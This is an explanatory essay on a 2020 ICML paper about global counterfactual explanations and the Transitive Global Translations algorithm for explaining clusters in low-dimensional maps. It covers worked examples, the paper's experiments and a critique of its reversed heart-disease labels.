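# Ameet Talwalkar and co-authors on explaining groups of points in low-dimensional representations

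## The analyst's question and the explanation proposed

*Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations* is a machine-learning paper by Gregory Plumb, Jonathan Terhorst, Sriram Sankararaman and Ameet Talwalkar, posted in March 2020 and presented that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It concerns a common way of exploring large tables of data, in which a computer compresses the table into a simple picture and the analyst sees clumps of points and has to work out what they are. The authors propose a form for the answer, called a global counterfactual explanation (GCE), and an algorithm for finding such answers, called Transitive Global Translations (TGT).

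The analyst first learns a low-dimensional representation, a function r that takes a point with many features and returns a few coordinates, often two. Plotting those coordinates gives a map on which similar points tend to sit together. The analyst then marks out groups of nearby points on the map and compares the groups to decide what each one represents. Plumb and colleagues take the map and the groups as given and work on the comparison.

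Their main example uses bipolar cells from the mouse retina, which are neurons that carry signals onward from the eye's light-detecting rods and cones. Biologists would like a complete list of the many types of bipolar cell, and one way to get it is to measure which genes each cell uses. A cell that uses a gene makes RNA copies of it, so the number of copies in the cell shows how strongly it expresses the gene. These measurements form single-cell RNA data, a table with an entry for every gene in every cell. In 2016 Karthik Shekhar and colleagues published such a table for 27,499 mouse bipolar cells. They sorted the cells into 15 types, two of them new, according to *Cartography of Genomic Interactions Enables Deep Analysis of Single-Cell Expression Data*.

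Nobody can see cell types by looking at a table with thousands of columns, so Plumb and colleagues reduce it with scvis, a program that Ding, Condon and Shah published in 2018 for this kind of data. It is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input in a narrow middle layer and learns to rebuild the input from the compressed values. These values serve as the coordinates on the map. Someone then picks out the groups by hand, as Reijnaers, van de Pavert and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, report from Plumb and colleagues' code, which they reran for a replication.

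At this point the analyst has a plot of numbered groups but doesn't know what the numbers stand for. The two axes have no units or biological names. The plot shows some distance between Group 3 and Group 17, but not which genes account for it. Shekhar and colleagues found marker genes for each type, genes whose activity sets that type apart, and then used them in microscopy to see what the cells of each type look like. According to *Cell ontology in an age of data-driven cell classification*, the results matched the classical types, some of which the RNA data divided further. A short list of genes is much easier to check under a microscope than a long one, which is one reason to want explanations that use few features.

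### Why the usual comparisons fall short

The simplest way to compare the two groups is to subtract each gene's mean expression in Group 3 from its mean expression in Group 17. The paper calls this baseline the difference between the means (DBM). The result is a vector with one entry per gene, and adding it to every cell in Group 3 moves that group's mean to the mean of Group 17.

Almost every gene differs at least a little between two groups of cells, so the DBM vector changes many hundreds of genes. Plumb and colleagues shortened it by keeping the 250 largest changes and setting the rest to zero. When they ran the Group 3 cells altered this way through the model again, the cells no longer landed in Group 17.

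For example, suppose that r adds up the expression of 1,000 genes and that two groups differ by one unit in each gene. The full DBM vector moves the first group 1,000 units, which is the full distance to the second. If the vector is cut to 250 genes, it moves the group only a quarter of the way, because the small changes in the other 750 genes add up to most of the distance. A vector with 250 entries can still cover the whole distance, but it has to raise each gene by four units when the groups differ by only one. A sparse explanation can therefore correctly predict where the model will put the cells while misstating how much the groups differ in each gene.

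When truncated to 250 genes, the DBM vector fails to account for the map, but the genes it keeps are still the ones whose averages differ most. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that DBM describes the cells badly. The result counts against DBM only for someone who wants the explanation to account for the map.

Statistical testing is the other standard tool. For each gene, the analyst tests whether the means of the two groups differ by more than chance would produce, and reports the genes that pass. The authors point to a trade-off between power, the ability to detect real differences, and false positives. If 10,000 genes do not differ and the analyst accepts a 5% error rate for each test, about 500 will still pass. Dividing the error rate by the number of tests removes nearly all of those, but it also discards real differences, especially in small groups. The number of comparisons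 also grows quickly with the number of groups, since 15 groups make 105 pairs. Passing a test also doesn't show that a difference is large, because with thousands of cells even a trivial difference in a gene can be highly significant.

Plumb and colleagues also object that neither DBM nor testing uses r. The groups exist because r placed certain cells near each other, yet both methods compare the cells in the original table as if the labels had come from somewhere else. A gene can differ sharply between two groups without influencing where the model places them. The authors propose changing the features, running the altered points through r and seeing where it places them. The drawback is that an explanation that follows the model closely will also reproduce its mistakes.

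### One change for a whole group

Talwalkar and co-authors place their proposal among existing explanation methods by level and form. A local explanation covers a single point, while a global one covers many points or the whole model. The forms they distinguish are attribution, approximation and counterfactual.

An attribution method divides the credit for a model's output among the input features. Integrated Gradients, a well-known example, follows a straight line from a baseline input to the input of interest and adds up how much each feature contributes to the change in output along the way. An approximation replaces the model with a simpler one that a person can read, such as a linear formula that imitates the model near a given point. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. Reijnaers and colleagues give the example of a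 rejected loan applicant who learns that an extra €422.86 a month in income would have led to approval.

A counterfactual explanation suits the analyst's question best, because the analyst wants to know what would have to change about one group of cells for the model to place them where another group is. To use an attribution method such as Integrated Gradients, the analyst would first have to choose a baseline and decide how to treat an output with two coordinates. The result would show how much each feature contributed to the output, but not how to get from one group to the other.

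Ordinary counterfactuals are local, however. The loan applicant's €422.86 is a fact about one applicant, and an analyst with thousands of cells in a group does not want thousands of separate answers. Plumb and colleagues therefore ask for one change that works for the entire group. Write A for the initial group and B for the target group, both as sets of points in the original feature space. A GCE is a function t that alters the features of a point so that

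r(t(x)) lies in the region of the map occupied by B, for every x in A.

The explanation is global because the same t must work for every point. The condition applies only to the output of r, so an altered cell need not resemble a real Group 17 cell across all its genes, as long as the model places it among the Group 17 cells. "Counterfactual" here refers to altered numbers in a table. A GCE that raises a gene's expression value does not predict what would happen to a cell if someone raised that gene's expression in a mouse.

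The definition leaves t wide open, and without some restriction it is far too easy to satisfy. The function that replaces every cell in A with one particular cell from B meets the condition perfectly and explains nothing. Plumb and colleagues restrict t to translations:

t(x) = x + δ

where δ is a single vector that the function adds to every point in the group. The main attraction is that a person can read δ directly, as a list that raises one gene by so much and lowers another by so much. Counting its nonzero entries shows how complicated the explanation is. If at most k entries are nonzero, the explanation is k-sparse. Translations are also easy to combine, because negating δ reverses the change and adding two vectors performs one change after the other. The authors rely on this to keep the explanations consistent across all the groups.

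Researchers who study automated decisions have since used "global counterfactual explanation" in a second sense, to mean a small set of actions that would get many people a better decision. *GLANCE*, by Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, uses the term this way, with loan approvals among its examples. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni's *GLOBE-CE* (2023) belongs to the same line of work, although it also uses translations, scaled up or down for different people.

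### Correctness and coverage

In practice, δ rarely moves every point into the target group, so the authors replace that requirement with two scores. Both use a threshold ε, the maximum distance at which two points on the map count as near each other. The expression 1[...] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false.

correctness(t) = (1/|A|) × the sum over x in A of 1[some y in B has ‖r(t(x)) − r(y)‖² ≤ ε]

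coverage(t) = (1/|B|) × the sum over y in B of 1[some x in A has ‖r(y) − r(t(x))‖² ≤ ε]

Correctness is the share of translated points that land near some point of the target group. Coverage is the share of target points that have some translated point near them. An explanation needs both, because a translation that moves all of A onto one dense spot in the middle of B has perfect correctness but covers only a small part of B.

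The paper uses a small example to show that the two scores can differ. Let each point have one feature and let r(x) = x, so that the map is the same as the data. Group 0 is {−0.1, 0, 0.1}, Group 1 is {9, 10, 11}, and ε is 0.25, so two points are near each other if they are at most 0.5 apart. The group means differ by 10, and adding 10 to Group 0 gives {9.9, 10, 10.1}. All three points are near the target point 10, so correctness is 1. The target points 9 and 11 are each 0.9 away from the closest translated point, so coverage is 1/3. Subtracting 10 from Group 1 gives {−1, 0, 1}. Only the middle point is near any point in Group 0, so correctness is 1/3, but it is near all of them, so coverage is 1.

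A better choice of δ raises coverage, but only to 2/3. Adding 9.5 to Group 0 gives {9.4, 9.5, 9.6}, which keeps correctness at 1 and brings both 9 and 10 within range. No δ can do better, because the translated group is always 0.2 wide and covers at most 1.2 units with a margin of 0.5 on each side, while Group 1 is 2 units wide. The groups differ in spread as well as in position, and a translation changes only a group's position.

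Multiplying each point of Group 0 by 10 and then adding 10 would solve this case completely, because it gives exactly {9, 10, 11}. Reijnaers and colleagues suggest a similar extension that gives each feature its own scaling factor as well as its own shift. They think people could still understand the result, for example as a statement that a monthly income twice as large would have changed the decision. Rotations would be more flexible still, but each new feature value would then combine several old ones, so the explanation would no longer be a plain list of changes.

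The scores in the example swap when the direction reverses because r is linear. For any linear r, the correctness of going from A to B by adding δ equals the coverage of going from B to A by subtracting δ, since both are computed from the same distances. The two can differ when r is a nonlinear neural network such as scvis.

All of these numbers depend on ε. If ε is large enough, every point is near every other and any translation scores 1. How strict a given ε is also depends on the scale of the map. If the map is shrunk to a tenth of its size, every squared distance falls to a hundredth of its value, so a strict threshold becomes very loose. Plumb and colleagues choose ε by comparing each group with itself, with no translation applied, and raising the threshold until the score is between 0.95 and 1. This is sensible, since a group should count as similar to itself and ε should be no larger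 than that requires.

As printed, though, the formula cannot be used this way. When A and B are the same group and t changes nothing, every point matches itself at distance zero, so the score is 1 for any ε, including zero. The actual computation must differ from the printed formula. Reijnaers and colleagues found no values of ε in the paper and took them from the original code: 1.5 for a dataset on Boston housing, 0.75 for one on iris flowers and 1.0 for one on heart disease. They report that the code checks a choice of ε using the mean, minimum and maximum of the groups' scores against themselves. In their own reimplementation the mean of these scores was often below 1, which the printed formula could not produce. It was 0.96 for the iris data even under principal component analysis, a linear method that places points without randomness. The computation may forbid a point from matching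 itself, which would make the score the share of points with a neighbour from their own group within range. This is a guess from the numbers, as the replication does not spell the step out. Reijnaers and colleagues consider the lack of detail about ε a minor limitation. In their own experiments they rescaled each map to a fixed variance so that one threshold would not be stricter on some maps than on others.

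## How the method computes sparse and consistent translations

Correctness and coverage evaluate a given translation. To find one, Plumb and colleagues use gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. It starts from some translation δ, calculates which small change would most reduce a measure of error called the loss, makes that change and repeats.

Correctness is hard to optimize directly with this procedure because it changes in jumps. A translated point either lies within the threshold ε of the target group or it doesn't, so a slight change to δ usually leaves the score unchanged. While the translated group is still far from its target, correctness stays at zero when δ changes slightly in any direction, so the procedure has no slope to follow.

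### From correctness to a usable loss

A smoother measure is the squared distance from each translated point to the nearest point of the target group, averaged over the initial group:

(1/|A|) × the sum over x in A of the smallest ‖r(x + δ) − r(y)‖² for any y in B

This drops ε, and nearly every change to δ now changes the loss a little. But the loss can be as low when the whole group is at one edge of its target as when it is in the middle. In the earlier example, the groups are {−0.1, 0, 0.1} and {9, 10, 11}, with r(x) = x. Starting from δ = 0, the nearest target point for all three points is 9, so gradient descent settles at δ = 9. A stray target point between two groups on a map could stop it even earlier. The computation is also heavy. With 1,000 cells in each group, every step runs 1,000 altered cells through r and compares a million pairs.

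Plumb and colleagues therefore compare averages. Write x̄_A for the mean of the initial group in the original features, and r̄_A and r̄_B for the mean positions of the two groups on the map. The loss becomes

‖r(x̄_A + δ) − r̄_B‖²

and each step runs a single altered point through r. In exchange, the loss no longer depends on the shape or spread of either group. For the same two groups it is lowest at δ = 10, although δ = 9.5 gives better coverage with the same correctness. The mean of a crescent-shaped group can lie in the hollow of the crescent, where there may be no cells at all. Averaging before applying r also matters when r is nonlinear. If r(x) = x² and the group is {−1, 1}, both points land at 1, but their mean lands at 0. The shortcut works best for compact groups of similar size, on a map that is close to linear across the width of a group.

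### Choosing a sparse answer

Many different translations can bring this loss to zero, which is easiest to see when r is linear. Then r(x) = Wx for some matrix W, and the loss is zero exactly when

Wδ = r̄_B − r̄_A

For a two-dimensional map, this gives two equations with one unknown per feature. With thousands of genes, there are infinitely many solutions. The difference between the means (DBM) is one of them, but it usually changes every gene.

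To choose a sparse solution, the authors borrow from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that recovers a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. This is possible when most of the entries are zero. Ideally the computer would pick the solution with the fewest nonzero entries, but there are about 10²³ ways to choose ten features out of 1,000. The usual substitute is to keep the L1 norm small. The L1 norm, written ‖δ‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Adding it to the squared distance gives the loss that Transitive Global Translations (TGT) uses:

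loss(δ) = ‖r(x̄_A + δ) − r̄_B‖² + λ‖δ‖₁

The number λ sets how much weight sparsity gets.

For example, suppose there are three features, W has the rows (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), and the target group is shifted by (2, 0) from the initial group. If the group means differ by (0.8, 0, 0.4), the DBM answer produces this shift, since 2 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 2. So does (1, 0, 0), which changes only the first feature. The L1 penalty favours this sparse answer, whose L1 norm is 1, over the DBM answer, whose norm is 1.2. A penalty on the sum of squares would favour the DBM answer, at 0.8 against 1, because squaring penalises one large change more than several small ones.

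The penalty also shrinks the selected translation. If only the first feature changes, by an amount a, the loss is (2a − 2)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 1 − λ/8. At λ = 0.8 the entry is 0.9 and the group moves 1.8 units instead of 2. At λ = 8 the entry reaches zero, leaving no explanation. λ therefore needs tuning. In their replication, Reijnaers and colleagues tried eleven values from 0 to 5, with five runs of each, and kept the best set of translations for each number of features k. At λ = 5, the entry in this example would be 0.375 and the group would move less than half the distance.

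Compressed sensing theorems give conditions under which the L1 method recovers the true signal, but they provide little assurance here. Identifying an arbitrary k-sparse signal without ambiguity takes at least 2k measurements, and a two-dimensional map provides only two. In the example, even a one-feature answer is ambiguous, because (0, 0, 2) also produces the right shift. The method rejects that answer only because its L1 norm is larger. The technique gives the analyst a short explanation of the map, but it doesn't guarantee that the features in the explanation are the ones in which the groups really differ.

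In the example, the penalty selects the first feature because W gives it a weight of 2 and the third a weight of 1, so a unit of change in the first moves the group twice as far. Suppose the third feature were a gene that switches on the first. A biologist would care most about the third, but the penalty would still select the first because the encoder (the part of the model that computes r) weights it more heavily. The choice of units can also change which feature is selected. If someone recorded the third feature in units four times as large, its values would shrink to a quarter and its weight in W would have to rise to 4 to keep the map unchanged. The penalty would then select the third feature, though nothing about the cells had changed. Putting all the features on a common scale first makes sense, but choosing that scale means deciding which changes count as small.

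### One vector per group

If the method explained each pair of groups separately, its explanations might be inconsistent. It might attribute the difference between Groups 1 and 2 to one set of genes and the difference between Groups 2 and 1 to another. Plumb and colleagues therefore require the explanations to be symmetric and transitive. Symmetry means the explanation from Group 1 to Group 2 is the exact reverse of the one from Group 2 to Group 1. Transitivity means the explanations from Group 1 to Group 2 and from Group 2 to Group 3 add up to the explanation from Group 1 to Group 3.

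TGT guarantees both by choosing a reference group, Group 0, and storing one vector δⱼ for the translation from Group 0 to each other group j. It builds every other explanation by going back to the reference group and out again:

δ(i to j) = δⱼ − δᵢ

with δ₀ = 0. Swapping i and j flips the sign, which gives symmetry. For transitivity, (δ₂ − δ₁) + (δ₃ − δ₂) = δ₃ − δ₁, because δ₂ cancels. Fifteen groups need only 14 vectors to cover all 105 pairs. The choice of reference group does not limit which explanations are possible, since any consistent set of translations can take any group as its starting point.

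Training adjusts all the vectors together:

1. Set every δⱼ to zero.
2. Pick two different groups at random, i as the initial group and j as the target.
3. Form δ(i to j) and compute its loss, including the penalty.
4. Compute the gradient g, which lists how fast the loss rises as each entry of δ(i to j) rises.
5. Subtract αg/2 from δⱼ and add αg/2 to δᵢ, where α is a small step size. If one of the two is the reference group, the other takes the whole step.
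6. Repeat until the loss stops improving.

The signs differ in step 5 because δᵢ enters the explanation with a minus sign. Splitting the step in half makes δ(i to j) change by −αg in total, the same as when the reference group is one of the pair. (The paper's pseudo-code tests for index 1 here, which looks like a mistake, since the text makes Group 0 the reference.) The penalty in step 3 applies to the explanation between the two chosen groups, so training favours sparse explanations for all pairs, not only those that include the reference group.

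Because the loop picks pairs in both directions, it also helps coverage, which the loss leaves out. For a linear r, correctness from B to A equals coverage from A to B, so improving one improves the other. When r is nonlinear, the two can differ. In their replication, Reijnaers and colleagues got identical average scores for correctness and coverage on every linear map, but on heart-disease data they got 0.40 and 0.51 with locally linear embedding, a nonlinear method that tries to preserve each point's relation to its neighbours. But training in both directions cannot correct a difference in spread. For a linear r, the loss is the same in either direction, so the reverse pairs add no information.

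Plumb and colleagues also see consistency as a guard against translations that resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, odd changes that exploit a quirk of a neural network to produce an output no person would expect. Each δⱼ has to work for every pair that includes group j, so a translation that worked only through a quirk near one group would probably fail for other pairs. This argument is reasonable for quirks confined to one part of the feature space, but consistency does not help against a quirk that applies everywhere. If a linear encoder gave an irrelevant feature a weight of 1,000, changing that feature by 0.002 would move any group two units, and translations built on it would be perfectly symmetric and transitive.

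Inconsistency is also one reason not to adapt Integrated Gradients, the attribution method that follows a straight line between two inputs. Another is that its scores cannot serve as a translation, as the three-feature example shows. With the mean of the first group as the baseline and the mean of the second as the input, the scores for the first map coordinate are 1.6, 0 and 0.4. They correctly add up to the shift of 2, but they are in map units, so adding them to the features would move the group 3.6 units. The scores are also no sparser than the DBM vector unless the model ignores some features. Reversing the line reverses the sign of every score, so symmetry holds, but on a curved map the scores for going from Group 1 to Group 2 and then to Group 3 need not match those for the direct line from Group 1 to Group 3. An analyst could avoid some of these problems by using the scores only to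 rank features, but would still have to find out how much to change each one.

### Cutting to k features

Gradient steps rarely leave an entry at exactly zero, so the trained vectors can contain many tiny values. After training, TGT therefore keeps the k entries of an explanation with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. This truncation can break the consistency that the reference group guarantees.

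If the data have two features and k = 1, with δ₁ = (3, 0) and δ₂ = (0, 2), the explanation from Group 1 to Group 2 is δ₂ − δ₁ = (−3, 2). Keeping only the entry with the largest absolute value gives (−3, 0). The explanations from Group 0 to Group 1 and from Group 1 to Group 2 then add up to (0, 0), but the direct explanation from Group 0 to Group 2 is (0, 2). The truncated explanation from Group 1 to Group 2 is also identical to the one from Group 1 to Group 0, so an analyst would see the same explanation for two different groups. Truncation does preserve symmetry, because a vector and its negative have their largest absolute values in the same entries.

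The alternative is to truncate the stored vectors and then subtract. Transitivity holds again, but an explanation between two groups can use up to 2k features. In the example it would be (−3, 2), which uses two. The paper does not specify which vector TGT truncates, and Reijnaers and colleagues say only that truncation follows training. Either way, TGT cannot guarantee both k-sparse explanations for every pair and exact transitivity. An analyst could keep both by choosing the same k features for all groups, but those features would suit some pairs badly.

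When the cut applies to each pair's explanation, the L1 norm of the mismatch among three groups is at most the sum of the absolute values of the entries discarded from the three explanations. If those entries are all tiny, transitivity nearly holds. It fails badly when k is small and the groups differ in different features, as distinct cell types may well do.

### What the map must allow

TGT needs a function r that accepts altered points and a gradient that shows how its output changes with the input. Ordinary t-SNE, a popular method for drawing such maps, provides neither because it directly adjusts the positions of a fixed set of points and has no rule for placing an altered one. Parametric t-SNE can be used because it trains a neural network to place the points.

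TGT does not require an exact gradient. Reijnaers and colleagues estimated gradients numerically, by changing each feature slightly and measuring the change in the loss. This let them apply TGT to six other kinds of map without differentiating the maps' code. The estimate takes roughly one extra run of r per feature at every step. That is manageable for the 13 features of the Boston housing data, where the full set of runs took about 3.7 hours with a neural network and 0.3 hours with principal component analysis, but it would be very slow with thousands of genes. They also point out that a variational autoencoder draws each point's position from a probability distribution, so the same cell can land in different places on different runs. Using the centre of that distribution as r(x) removes the randomness.

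### Later designs

Two later methods relax the requirement that every point in a group move by the same vector. In *GLOBE-CE*, Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni keep a single direction δ but scale it separately for each point, so that x becomes x + sδ, where s depends on x. They sample random directions of fixed cost, keep the one that changes the most predictions, and then find the smallest s that changes each point's prediction. They reason that a fixed translation has to be long enough for the point furthest from the model's decision boundary, which makes it longer than the other points need. They also object that Plumb and colleagues aim at the training data instead of the decision boundary, and do not handle categorical features such as type of employment.

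The objection to a fixed translation length fits loan decisions better than maps. A loan applicant can go past the decision boundary and still get the loan, but a cell that goes too far leaves the target group, and a map has no decision boundary unless someone adds one. If the points in {−0.1, 0, 0.1} moved only as far as needed to reach the group {9, 10, 11}, all three would land at 8.5, the near edge of the target, and cover only a third of it. Moving them by 9, 10 and 11 would cover all of it, which no fixed translation can do. The analyst would then have to interpret a range of sizes as well as a direction, and would lose the simple arithmetic that makes TGT's explanations consistent. The experiments in *GLOBE-CE* use a rule-based method called AReS as the baseline, so they do not test the criticism of TGT directly.

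*GALACTIC* (Fragkathoulas, Palpanas and colleagues, 2026) explains clusters of time series, such as sensor readings, with several vectors per cluster. Many clustering algorithms have no rule for assigning a new series, so the method first trains a classifier to reproduce the cluster labels. It then searches for small changes that make the classifier assign individual series to another cluster, altering only the stretches of time that matter most to the classifier's accuracy. From these candidates it picks a small set by minimum description length, which favours the shortest combined description of the explanation and the cases it fails to explain. It adds another vector only if the newly explained series shorten this description by more than the vector lengthens it.

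On ArrowHead, a dataset whose series have 251 time steps, the best version moved 75.9% of series to another cluster and changed 102 steps on average. A version of GLOBE-CE that Fragkathoulas and colleagues adapted for the comparison moved 54.6% and changed all 251 steps. The tests used known class labels as the clusters, not groups discovered by an algorithm or an analyst. They also defined success more loosely than Plumb and colleagues did, counting any change that moved a series into any other cluster. Such a change shows how to leave a cluster, but an analyst comparing Group 3 with Group 17 needs to know how those two groups differ.

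## Do the explanations match the model and the data?

An explanation can account for a map and still miss what really distinguishes the groups. If scvis had separated two groups of cells because technicians processed them on different days, an accurate explanation of the map would list the genes that the handling affected. Plumb and colleagues therefore test separately whether TGT's explanations are faithful to the model and whether they reflect real patterns in the data, and their evidence for the first is much stronger.

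### Faithfulness to the model

The authors trained scvis on four datasets and picked out groups on each map. One dataset was the RNA data from bipolar cells, and the other three, from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), cover iris flowers, housing in Boston and heart patients. The authors then compared TGT with DBM at a range of sparsity levels, averaging correctness and coverage over all pairs of groups at each level.

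*Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations* reports that TGT did at least as well as DBM and usually better. On Iris, explanations with one feature worked almost as well as those with all four. Explanation quality fell sharply with fewer than five of the 13 features on Boston Housing and fewer than three of the 13 on Heart Disease. On the RNA data, TGT clearly beat DBM at 250 genes, and its lead grew as the number of genes fell. Its 250-gene translation also moved Group 3 onto Group 17, which the truncated DBM vector did not do.

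Part of TGT's lead comes from the choice of baseline. A truncated DBM vector usually falls short of its target, and an analyst could fix some of that by lengthening the vector to move the group closer. The paper does not include this baseline, so it's unclear how much of the lead comes from choosing better features and how much from choosing better amounts to change them by.

The averages also give every pair of groups the same weight. The heart map's eight groups range from five people to 108, so a translation that works for the smallest group counts as much as one that works for the largest.

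Plumb and colleagues also checked whether TGT keeps to the same features when an analyst asks for a shorter explanation. If e₁ is the shorter explanation and e₂ the longer one, then

similarity(e₁, e₂) = (the sum of |e₁[i]| over every feature i that e₂ also changes) / ‖e₁‖₁

Suppose the shorter explanation raises gene A by 3 and gene B by 1, while the longer one changes genes A, C and D. The similarity is 3/4, because three of the four units of change fall on a gene that both explanations use. DBM always scores 1, since it makes its shorter explanations by truncating the same vector. TGT solves a new problem at each level of sparsity and could switch features, but its shorter explanations mostly used a subset of the features in the longer ones. Using their own implementation and a variational autoencoder, Reijnaers and colleagues got average similarities of 0.99 on Housing, 1.00 on Iris and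 0.98 on Heart Disease.

However, an explanation with high similarity isn't necessarily correct. On a Housing map made with locally linear embedding, Reijnaers and colleagues found a similarity of 1.00 but a correctness of only 0.20.

### A cause and its copy

To test the claim about real patterns, Talwalkar and his co-authors built a dataset whose causes they knew. It has 400 points with four features each. The features x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, plus some noise, so together they produce four groups. The feature x₃ is only noise, and x₄ is a copy of x₁ with a little more noise. They trained an autoencoder to compress the points to two dimensions, and the four groups appeared on the map.

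| Translation | Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 to 1 | TGT | −1.09 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Group 0 to 1 | DBM | −1.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −1.03 |
| Group 0 to 2 | TGT | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Group 0 to 2 | DBM | −0.01 | 0.97 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Group 0 to 3 | TGT | −0.99 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Group 0 to 3 | DBM | −1.02 | 1.03 | −0.01 | −1.03 |

The two methods explained the map equally well. DBM changes x₄ whenever it changes x₁, while TGT leaves x₄ unchanged. Since x₄ does not cause the groups, Plumb and colleagues conclude that only TGT identified the causal structure.

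This conclusion is too strong, because the L1 penalty selects features by their weight in the encoder, whether or not they are causes. With principal component analysis as the encoder, TGT would tend to keep the copy, x₄, and drop the cause, x₁. Principal component analysis gives x₄ slightly more weight than x₁, because x₄ has all the variation of x₁ plus some of its own.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that the encoder did respond to x₄. Talwalkar and his co-authors adapted Integrated Gradients to groups by training a classifier on top of the map to predict each point's group, then averaging the attributions over all pairs of points from two groups. This method gave substantial credit to x₁, x₂ and x₄. Integrated Gradients gives no credit to a feature that doesn't affect a model's output, so x₄ must have affected where the encoder placed points. TGT left out x₄ because the groups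 could reach their targets without it. The resulting explanation is shorter but doesn't reveal which feature is the cause.

The translated points are also unlike anything in the autoencoder's training data, where x₄ always stays close to x₁. Moving Group 0 to Group 1 with TGT lowers x₁ by about one and leaves x₄ unchanged, which produces points with x₁ near 0 and x₄ near 1. If someone actually lowered x₁, x₄ would fall too, as it does in the DBM translation. Leaving out x₄ may suit an analyst who wants a short description, but it hides a difference of a full unit from one who wants to know how the groups differ.

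TGT's changes can also be smaller than the actual differences between groups. The mean of x₂ differs by 1.03 between Groups 0 and 3, but TGT changes x₂ by only 0.71. The L1 penalty shrinks the changes, and the map can place points in the target group before they have moved the full difference.

### Changes planted in the data

The authors also tested TGT on real data where the correct explanation was known. They copied one group, shifted one or two of its features by a set amount plus a little noise, and added the altered copy to the dataset as a new group. They then used TGT to explain the difference between the original group and its copy.

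On Iris, Plumb and colleagues lowered sepal width by 0.4. On Housing, they raised the share of land zoned for large residential lots by 0.9 and lowered the tax rate by 0.5. On Heart Disease, they lowered the resting electrocardiogram value by 0.9 and raised exercise-induced angina by 0.6. These amounts are in the units of the model's inputs, not in dollars or centimetres. In all three datasets, TGT identified the altered features and roughly how much each had changed. Plumb and colleagues attribute the errors in the amounts to the L1 penalty.

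They ran this test twice, once with the original map and once after retraining the model on the enlarged dataset, and TGT recovered the changes both times. With the original map, adding the new group barely altered the explanations between the old groups. After retraining, those explanations were generally similar but somewhat noisier. This is good evidence that TGT does not produce arbitrary lists of features, since a method that did would be unlikely to find the planted ones twice.

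But the test suits TGT unusually well, because the planted change is itself a sparse translation, the only kind of explanation TGT can produce. The authors also chose changes that kept the new points roughly within the range of the data and made them form a distinct group on the map, so the model had to be sensitive to the altered features.

DBM would also pass this test. The copy matches the original exactly in every feature the authors did not change, so subtracting the means gives zero for those features and the full planted amount for the rest, without shrinkage. The experiment therefore supports the claim that TGT can recover a real difference, but not that it does so better than subtraction. A harder test would plant a change that also disturbs correlated features, or one that widens a group instead of moving it.

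### Agreement with domain knowledge

The UCI datasets come with labels, such as the species of each flower, which neither the map nor TGT uses. Plumb and colleagues compared the labels with the groups and asked whether TGT's explanations made sense.

On Iris the groups nearly match the species. One contains 48 flowers, all setosa; another has 44 versicolour and 12 virginica; and the third has 38 virginica and 5 versicolour. The authors trained a small decision tree to predict the species, and it relied on petal width, as did TGT's one-feature explanations. This is a reasonable check because the tree learned from labels that TGT never used, but it's not a strong one, since petal length and petal width rise and fall together in these flowers and either would separate the species fairly well.

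On Boston Housing, the authors looked at two pairs of groups. Prices are considerably higher in Group 2 than in Group 0, and TGT's explanation from Group 0 to Group 2 raises the share of land zoned for large lots and lowers taxes and access to radial highways. The authors interpret this as a move from the city to the suburbs. Groups 3 and 5 have similar prices, and the main change between them is a move to the bank of the Charles River.

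Both explanations also change a feature called B, which the dataset's creators computed by subtracting 0.63 from the share of Black residents in each town, squaring the result and multiplying by 1,000. A lower B can therefore mean either a higher or a lower share, depending on whether the town's share starts below or above 0.63. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting a change in B would require a measurement that the dataset lacks.

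### The reversed heart labels

In the heart data, Group 1 had a balanced risk of heart disease, Group 3 a low risk and Group 6 a high risk. TGT's explanation from Group 1 to Group 3 lowered the chest-pain value and added exercise-induced angina, chest pain brought on by exertion. The authors concluded that exercise-induced angina, not heart disease, explained the symptoms of people in Group 3. The key difference between Groups 1 and 6 was that Group 1 consisted of men and Group 6 of women. The authors considered this consistent with heart disease being the leading cause of death among women.

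The labels behind these readings are almost certainly reversed. The paper's counts for the eight groups add up to 164 people with heart disease and 138 without. *Heart Disease Databases* (Aha, 1988), which documents the original data, lists 164 of the 303 Cleveland patients as free of heart disease and 139 as having it.

The error likely comes from a copy of the data on Kaggle, the dataset-sharing site. Burleigh (2020) noticed that many risk factors in this copy appeared to be linked to less disease, and learned from other users' comments that its labels are reversed, so that 1 means no disease. The file has 165 ones and 138 zeros. Epistasis Lab (2020) found one duplicate row in the heart data. If that row is among the 165, removing it leaves 164 and 138, the counts in the paper. These counts clearly differ from UCI's, but Plumb and colleagues cite UCI as their source, so how they got the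 file is a guess.

Correcting the labels turns the risks around:

| Group | People | With disease, as printed | With disease, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 57% | 43% |
| 3 | 66 | 21% | 79% |
| 6 | 67 | 88% | 12% |

The women in Group 6 become a low-risk group, which fits Burleigh's finding that, with the correct labels, disease was more common among men. This doesn't conflict with the fact the authors cited, that the disease is the leading cause of death among women, because it can still be more common among men.

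Group 3 becomes a high-risk group. Exercise-induced angina is a classic symptom of coronary heart disease, so it makes more sense as a sign of high risk than as an alternative to the disease, and Burleigh found it more often in patients with disease. The lower chest-pain value also fits. The feature encodes the type of pain, not the amount. In the Kaggle file, 0 means asymptomatic and 3 means typical angina, and Burleigh found the asymptomatic type more often in patients with disease. If Plumb and colleagues used that file, the "decrease in chest pain" was a move towards the type associated with higher risk.

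None of this changes the translations, since TGT doesn't use the labels, and they agree better with medical knowledge after the correction. But the authors found a sensible story for each explanation even when the outcomes were the wrong way round, so their finding one is weak evidence that an explanation is right. The same problem affects the interpretation of the housing groups. It would have been a much better test if the authors had written down the features they expected before looking at the explanations.

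### Replication

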